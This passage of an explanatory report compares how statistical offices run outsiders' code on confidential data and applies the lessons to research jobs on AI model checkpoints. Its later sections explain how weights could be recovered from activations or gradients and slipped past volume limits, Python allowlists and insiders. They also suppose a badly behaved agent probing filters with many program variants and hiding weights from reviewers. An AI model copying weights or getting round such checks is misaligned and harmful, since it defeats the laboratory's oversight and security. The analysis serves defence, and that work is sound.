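When a job finishes, the researcher uses a tool called Airlock to view tables, graphs and log files inside the secure environment. Airlock restricts very large files and certain file types. Nobody else has to read the results at this stage, so OpenSAFELY relies on users' training and agreements, much as JoSuA does for its internal results.

To take files out, the researcher explains what each one shows and which protections it already has. Two trained checkers then review the request and approve it, reject it or ask for changes. By December 2024 the checkers had reviewed 12,700 outputs in 1,100 requests. Most checks took under 30 minutes and most requests took less than seven days, so researchers must have spent most of that time waiting for a checker to become free.

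In a pilot from July 2021 to April 2023, 50 projects ran more than 50,000 jobs but took out just over 5,000 files, so staff would have had far more to read if they had checked everything.

### OpenSAFELY after the pandemic

The Bennett Institute's *The future of OpenSAFELY* (2023) counted over 150 projects from 22 organisations. By spring 2026 the total had risen to more than 200 projects from at least 30 organisations, with over 100 published outputs. Growth had slowed, and the January 2026 minutes of OpenSAFELY's oversight group link lower demand to the rule that research had to concern COVID-19.

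In June 2025 NHS England told GPs that it meant to open the service to research on other diseases, and by January 2026 more than 80% of practices had agreed to take part. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) invited the first general applications in February. NHS England chooses the projects and charges £25,000 for each, a far larger share of a doctoral student's budget than of a drug trial's.

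Coverage had also shrunk, at least for a time. The institute's figure of 58 million patients includes both TPP's and EMIS's systems, but every request on real patients in the September 2025 and June 2026 listings ran on TPP's system, which is used by practices covering about 45% of the population. In January 2026 NHS England had just signed a contract with Optum, formerly EMIS, to restart the service on its system. The contract is worth £2.27 million for up to 12 months, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The institute's contract with NHS England was due to end in November 2026, and the two sides were hurrying to renew it.

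### Who lets a new method in

| | DataSHIELD | microdata.no | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Each data holder | Statistics Norway and Sikt, a state agency | NHS England, for each project |
| How a new method arrives | Someone writes a package and each site installs it | The owners add a command | The researcher writes it |
| Who sees the log | The data holder | The owners | Anyone |
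| Human check | Recommended before publication | None before results appear | Two people before release |

DataSHIELD's process for adding functions is the most open and perhaps the least settled. Anyone can write a package, and outside developers have contributed more than 20. *Federated generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* adds regressions that describe the spread of an outcome as well as its average, and *dstidyverse* adds a popular set of R tools for preparing data. If a hospital declines to install a package, analyses that depend on that package cannot include the hospital's patients.

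It is harder to establish whether a package is safe. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which presents a competing system, criticizes DataSHIELD for running only vetted functions. A hospital might see that restriction as a strength if someone had actually vetted the functions. But community packages come without a warranty, as *Capability and accuracy of usual statistical analyses in a real-world setting* notes, and in 2025 Avraam and colleagues were still developing a formal audit. Until that audit is available, a hospital has to review the code itself or trust its developers.

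The two owners of Norway's microdata.no decide together what to develop, according to Sikt's draft strategy, *Produktstrategi for microdata.no 2024-2028* (2024). Each command has the platform's protections from the start, but a researcher who needs an unusual model has to wait for the owners to build it. An OpenSAFELY researcher can write the same model and use it immediately. NHS England examines the purpose of the project rather than the model, with advice from a group representing GPs and another on the use of data.

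### What researchers miss

Users of all three systems cannot look through the rows for anything odd. *dsSynthetic* reports that DataSHIELD users find code harder to write and debug when they cannot see the data, and offers them artificial records to practise on. Nab and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with OpenSAFELY. Researchers cannot use its dummy data to judge whether a study is feasible, because the dummy patients are randomly generated and don't show how many real patients have the disease.

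New users also have a lot to learn. Mark Russell, a rheumatologist at King's College London, had never used GitHub or Python before OpenSAFELY. He praised the documentation and the experienced user whom the institute assigned to help him, but his account comes from the institute's own booklet, which is unlikely to include researchers who gave up. Developers also wrote most of the other accounts of these difficulties, so those accounts probably understate them.

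### What assessments found about security

*Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2020) concluded that an attacker who already knows something about a person could infer more from the summaries that systems such as DataSHIELD release. Those summaries might then legally count as personal data. That would be a problem for microdata.no, which can skip project approval only because its results are supposed to be anonymous.

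Statistics Norway's own staff express different levels of confidence in the tool. Schnelle and colleagues write that users cannot manipulate it to reveal confidential information. Klungre acknowledges that someone might still infer such information by combining results, and describes software that searches users' scripts for signs of misuse. Klungre's account is easier to believe, because Statistics Norway would not need to look for misuse if it had ruled it out. Avraam and colleagues also acknowledge that DataSHIELD can reduce the risk of disclosure but never eliminate it.

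OpenSAFELY's rule against researchers seeing patient records has exceptions. *Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study* explains that some Bennett Institute developers and lead researchers, under contract to NHS England, can open the tables of patient records, with codes in place of NHS numbers, because they need this access to build the tools.

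## What the record suggests for jobs run on AI model checkpoints

A statistical office that runs outsiders' code worries that a result will reveal a single row of its file, while an AI laboratory that runs such code on a checkpoint worries mainly that someone will copy all the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, beyond the reach of the laboratory's safeguards and monitoring.

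### What researchers do with a checkpoint

A checkpoint holds a model's weights as they stood at one moment in training, so a laboratory may keep many checkpoints of the same model. The weights form large matrices, several in each layer of the model. To run a language model, software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through the layers in order. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. After the last layer, the software calculates a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

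In the simplest experiment, researchers give the model test questions and count the right answers. They also study its internals, reading activations to find where the model represents a fact or changing them to see whether the answer changes. They compute gradients, which show how much the output would change if a given activation or weight changed slightly. They fine-tune models, which means continuing the training on new examples, for instance to learn how easily somebody could remove the safeguards. And they run the same test on two checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared.

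Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *NNsight and NDIF* using Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published. They prompt the model with "The truth is the" and set three of the numbers inside one layer to 10. The model then tends to reverse its meaning and produce "lie" instead of "truth". The checkpoint does not change, and the next run behaves normally.

Most research on the internals of AI models uses weak models. The same team surveyed 184 such papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much better open models existed. The largest models need many linked processors, and the companies that own the best ones keep the weights secret.

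### From a score to a tensor

NNsight, the team's software, lets a researcher write an experiment in a few lines of Python and send it to a remote computer:

```
with model.trace("Paris is the capital of", remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[10].output
    size = h.norm().save()
```

The second line picks out the activations of one layer. The third calculates their overall size, and `.save()` marks that figure for return, so the researcher receives one number. If the third line were `h.save()`, the researcher would receive the whole tensor (a block of numbers), perhaps 10,000 for each token.

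A laboratory could therefore sort operations by what comes back. The output rules in this sketch adapt the statistical offices' practice:

| Operation | What the result reveals | Possible output rule |
|---|---|---|
| Score one or two checkpoints on a test | A few numbers | Return at once |
| Generate text | What the model knows and is willing to write | Filter the content and limit the amount |
| Read logits | Scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens, and indirectly the last matrix | Return the top few, rounded |
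| Read or change activations | Thousands of numbers per token | Keep the raw numbers inside, return summaries and graphs |
| Compute gradients | Up to one number for every weight | Return sizes and rankings |
| Fine-tune | A new checkpoint | Keep it inside, return its scores |
| Read weights | The checkpoint itself | Refuse |

"Inside" means on the laboratory's machines, where the researcher's later jobs can still use the numbers. Staff would review only results that leave those machines, much as IAB's staff review only the JoSuA results intended for publication.

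Refusing the last operation does not keep the weights secret if users can combine the others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients help evaluators reverse engineer a model and might even let them recover its weights. Multiplication by a matrix shows why. Suppose a tiny matrix turns two inputs, *a* and *b*, into two outputs:

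first output = 0.3*a* − 1.2*b*
second output = 0.7*a* + 0.5*b*

A user who sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 gets back 0.3 and 0.7, two of the four weights. The gradient of the first output with respect to the inputs is 0.3 and −1.2, the two weights in the first row. Most of a large model's weights are in matrices that work this way. The experiment that turned "truth" into "lie" also set some of a matrix's inputs by hand.

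Even if such edits were also forbidden, a user who can read the activations before and after a matrix could recover its weights. For a matrix with 10,000 inputs, the user could collect 10,000 pairs of activations from ordinary prompts and solve for the weights with a large regression. Each step is something an honest researcher might do, as with the saturated models that worried German statisticians.

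### Two terabytes and one line

The obstacle for a thief is the amount of data. A matrix with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, which take up 200 MB at two bytes each. A large model has thousands of such matrices.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB. If a service returned at most 5 MB per job, as ANDRE did in 2012, a thief would need 400,000 outputs filled with weights to copy the whole model. That would take about 11 years at the rate LISSY's users together submitted programs from 2001 to 2003, which was 36,280 a year. A compressed copy would need fewer outputs, and part of a model may be worth stealing.

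The same limit hardly protects a survey. The records in ANDRE's family survey were 13,064 characters long, so one 5 MB output could hold more than 380 of them, and 27 outputs could hold a survey of 10,000 people. A shorter record would fit on one line, and releasing even one record breaks the promise of confidentiality made to the person it describes.

A laboratory has to limit the total output it releases across all accounts, because limits on each job or account still let a thief combine many small outputs. Suppose each account can collect 100 outputs of 5 MB a day. A thief with one stolen password would need 4,000 days to collect 2 TB, but a thief with a thousand passwords would need four days.

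Volume limits also do not protect short secrets. A model may contain somebody's telephone number or instructions for making a dangerous virus more contagious, and either would fit in an email. The results of fine-tuning can be compact too. A popular method called LoRA leaves each original matrix unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, a pair 16 numbers wide has 320,000 weights, 0.3% of the original. If a laboratory keeps a valuable skill in that form, a thief who already has the base model can steal the rest quickly.

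Minimum counts, the statistical offices' most common rule, have no direct counterpart for model checkpoints. An average over 20 doctors hides each doctor's income because the user can't choose the incomes, but a user running a model does choose its inputs. A matrix's average output over 1,000 prompts equals the matrix multiplied by the average input, so averaging hides nothing from someone who controls or can read that input. Requiring every result to cover at least 1,000 prompts might protect a confidential set of test questions, but it would not protect the weights.

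### Two services for open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs NNsight experiments free for anyone who registers. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed it with a computing centre at the University of Illinois. Its models have included Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and users can ask it to load others, including checkpoints.

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described, the researcher's computer turned the experiment into a graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which result feeds into which. It sent this graph as a text file, rather than sending a program. The graph could use the 217 basic tensor operations of PyTorch, the usual Python library for AI models. NDIF's machines inserted these operations between the model's own steps and returned only the values the researcher had saved.

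The graph worked like an allowlist, though its designers mainly wanted it so that users could share a model. Huge models take so long to load that NDIF keeps one copy running for everybody. Users who change weights change only a copy of them, so that their edits don't spoil other users' results. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, by contrast, let the company's researchers run arbitrary code on a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that each user therefore needed a separate copy of the model for safety.

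NDIF also has a good equivalent of the test file. A user's computer loads an empty version of the model, with the right layers and dimensions but no weights, and NNsight can check many programs against it before sending them. A company that keeps its model's dimensions secret could not give out an accurate empty version. It could offer a small open model with the same layer names instead, but researchers would then discover some mistakes only when they ran their programs on the real model.

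Thinking Machines, an American AI company, took a different approach with Tinker, which it launched in October 2025. Researchers write their own training program, but it runs on their own computer and sends the service only a few kinds of request. Thinking Machines lists the main ones as `forward_backward`, `optim_step`, `sample` and `save_state`. Its *TrainingClient* explains that `forward_backward` computes gradients and `optim_step` uses them to update the model. `sample` generates text, and `save_state` saves training progress. Tinker always trains by LoRA, even for models with a trillion parameters or more.

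Thinking Machines reported at the launch that the four requests were enough to carry out most common methods of training a finished model further. A Princeton team had already used them to train theorem provers, and a Stanford group had used them to train a model on chemistry problems.

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggests that AI companies could use the design internally. Many researchers could work through such requests without direct access to the model, so a company could give fewer people and AI systems access to the weights. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, was one of Tinker's first users.

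But none of the four requests reads activations, and adding one that did would run into the volume limit. To find the concepts a model uses, researchers often train sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into simpler parts, on 500 million activations or more. If each activation has 10,000 two-byte numbers, 500 million of them take up 10 TB, five times the size of the trillion-parameter checkpoint, so any cap that protected the weights would also block the export of the activations.

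The training has to run beside the model instead, as it can with NNsight, so the laboratory has to accept more of the researcher's code on the machine that holds the weights. Tight limits on output and on code are therefore hard to combine for this kind of research. A laboratory could offer Tinker's menu to most users and save the riskier service for the few projects that need it, as the ABS did when it sent people who wanted tables to TableBuilder and experienced researchers to DataLab.

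### How laboratories guard their weights

A 2024 report on securing model weights by the American research organisation RAND advised laboratories to keep copies on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and harden the software through which people use them. At the time, most of these measures had yet to be carried out.

A year later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described several such measures in use. To access weights, employees must identify themselves with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic had also started to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure it considered more unusual and experimental than the others.

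The limit on transfer speed relies on the checkpoint being large. At 100 MB a second, a thief could copy 2 TB in about five and a half hours. At 100 kB a second, it would take 231 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic hoped to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the company's system. In May 2025 it called its limits preliminary and gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how close it was to that goal.

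Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on computers with no connection to other networks. Outside researchers would then have to submit jobs on physical media, as LISSY's earliest users did with diskettes, unless somebody built a narrow, closely guarded channel for jobs.

Outside evaluators usually get much less access than NDIF's users do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in most current third-party evaluations, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that the most accurate evaluations need access to activations, gradients and fine-tuning. To reduce the risk of this access, it suggests either an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers or visits to the developer's offices. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*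 (2025) prefers visits but considers them unfeasible for now, so it turns to ways of securing remote evaluations.

Evaluators need to keep their tests secret from the laboratory, whereas researchers who sent jobs to statistical offices seldom had anything to hide. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that proposals to run evaluations on the developer's servers protect the model but expose the tests. A laboratory that has seen the questions could train its next model to answer them. OpenSAFELY can publish its researchers' code because nobody gains an unfair advantage by reading it, but a laboratory that reviews every job by hand would learn how the evaluator means to test its model.

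One remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. In one trial, evaluators could see a model's architecture but not its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* also defines "clean teams", staff who handle confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. A clean team could check evaluators' jobs without telling the people who train the models, but the evaluators would have to trust the laboratory to keep the two groups apart.

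People have tried most of the parts separately. NDIF has run outsiders' experiments, and Thinking Machines has offered a short menu of training requests, both on models with published weights. NDIF's *Get Started* stresses that all its models are open for public use, so a user who got around its restrictions would gain nothing secret. Anthropic has limited outbound data around secret weights, but its report does not describe outside researchers sending jobs to them. A separate output rule for each class of operation and a fixed data allowance for each project are inferences from the statistical offices' experience.

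### Python is harder to filter than SAS

LISSY's staff have to search four statistical packages for commands that display records, but Python can do nearly anything a computer can do. A Python program can also assemble a forbidden command while it runs, as could the SAS macros that ANDRE banned.

Software makers who have tried to restrict Python acknowledge that their restrictions have limits. Vizro, a tool for building charts and dashboards, lets AI-written code use only certain modules and functions, but its documentation warns that this "cannot guarantee absolute security". PandasAI's *Custom whitelisted dependencies* explains that programs have unrestricted use of any library added to that tool's allowlist. PyTorch contains functions that read and write files, so permitting 217 of its tensor operations is much safer than permitting the whole library.

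NNsight seems to have moved towards the looser kind of list. Its current page, *nnsight*, says users can write "ordinary Python" inside an experiment, including conditions and loops. In January 2026, NDIF's documentation for remote jobs had an entry for a "Python Module Whitelist". A looser list makes experiments easier to write, and for open models the extra risk is mostly to NDIF's own machines. NDIF also returns whatever a program prints, as log messages. For a secret model, a limit on output volume that counted only saved values would miss these messages, and ANDRE's staff learned from SAS logs how much can leak that way.

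In the discussion under *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, one participant pointed out that NNsight checks that submissions contain only genuine PyTorch operations. Another replied that Tinker makes security much easier because no user's code runs on the machine with the weights. Both are right, but an allowlist for Python will probably have a flaw. A laboratory that accepts submitted code should run jobs on machines whose only outbound connection is a narrow channel for results, in case someone finds that flaw.

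### Methods that change every month

Statistical methods change slowly. A researcher who had averages, tables and a few regressions in 2003 could do much of what a researcher does today. But researchers who study AI models invent techniques all the time. If each new technique needed approval, as new DataSHIELD functions do at every hospital, the approved list would always be out of date.

Listing basic operations instead of finished methods makes it easier for users to run new techniques. A new training technique is usually a new arrangement of the same gradients and updates, so Tinker's users don't have to wait for Thinking Machines to add it. NNsight's tensor operations have the same advantage. However, someone trying to solve for a matrix of weights needs the same basic operations. An operator can write an output rule for a finished method, such as "return the accuracy and nothing else",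 but it is harder to write one for a multiplication because it can be part of any calculation.

The laboratory could offer both, with quick release for finished methods it has examined and a smaller allowance of data for everything else. FAST, the Australian prototype, already works roughly this way for tables, but no one seems to have tried it on a checkpoint.

### Jobs that AI agents write

NNsight's page now includes instructions to help AI agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write experiments correctly. The average LISSY user sent about 170 programs a year. An agent can send that many in an afternoon, and a laboratory may have thousands of agents. At JoSuA's average of 16 minutes per review, people would need more than 2,600 hours to check 10,000 jobs.

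A limit on output volume still works against agents that send many jobs, if each result is small. Suppose every job returns at most 1 kB of scores, and agents send 10,000 jobs a day. Even if every byte secretly carried a piece of the weights, copying 2 TB of weights would take 2 billion jobs, or nearly 550 years. With outputs of 5 MB, it would take 40 days.

Other safeguards from the statistical offices weaken more. LISSY relies partly on a pledge signed by researchers, who could damage their careers by breaking it. An agent has no career to lose, so the person or organisation that runs it would have to sign and answer for what it sends. A badly behaved agent could also probe a filter with a thousand slightly different versions of a program. LIS's newer practice of setting suspicious jobs aside without an explanation would therefore work better with agents than its old one, and ANDRE's rule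 of one job at a time would also help.

AI systems could do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine changes to its code. Reviewing other agents' jobs for hidden copying is harder, because the reviewer would have to recognise weights disguised as scores or text. A company should test an AI reviewer with deliberate attempts at theft before relying on it.

### The people who maintain the filter

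Remote execution requires trusting the data holder's staff instead of the researcher. Statistical offices could accept this because their staff work under confidentiality laws and few buyers would pay much for a household survey. A leading model's weights are worth far more, and the engineers who run a job service can change its allowlist, raise its limits or switch off its logs.

Anthropic's 2025 standard covered only part of this danger. In it, the company promised strong controls on "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process weights. The standard did not aim to stop "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. This group would include nearly everyone who could maintain a service for running jobs on checkpoints. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a LessWrong post, disputes that the company met even this standard.

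Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one employee to act alone. So do Anthropic's signed code changes and extra reviews for the most sensitive code, which would apply naturally to an allowlist. Redwood's suggestion to move ordinary research onto an interface would reduce the number of insiders, leaving a small group that could be watched closely.

As a further precaution, a laboratory could adapt OpenSAFELY's public log. It could hardly publish evaluators' jobs, but it could send a running record of them, including the size of every output, to an outside body, where its own engineers could not edit it. The record could leave out the test questions. An engineer who quietly raised the output limit would then leave evidence that the company could not erase, at least if output sizes were measured somewhere the engineer could not also change.
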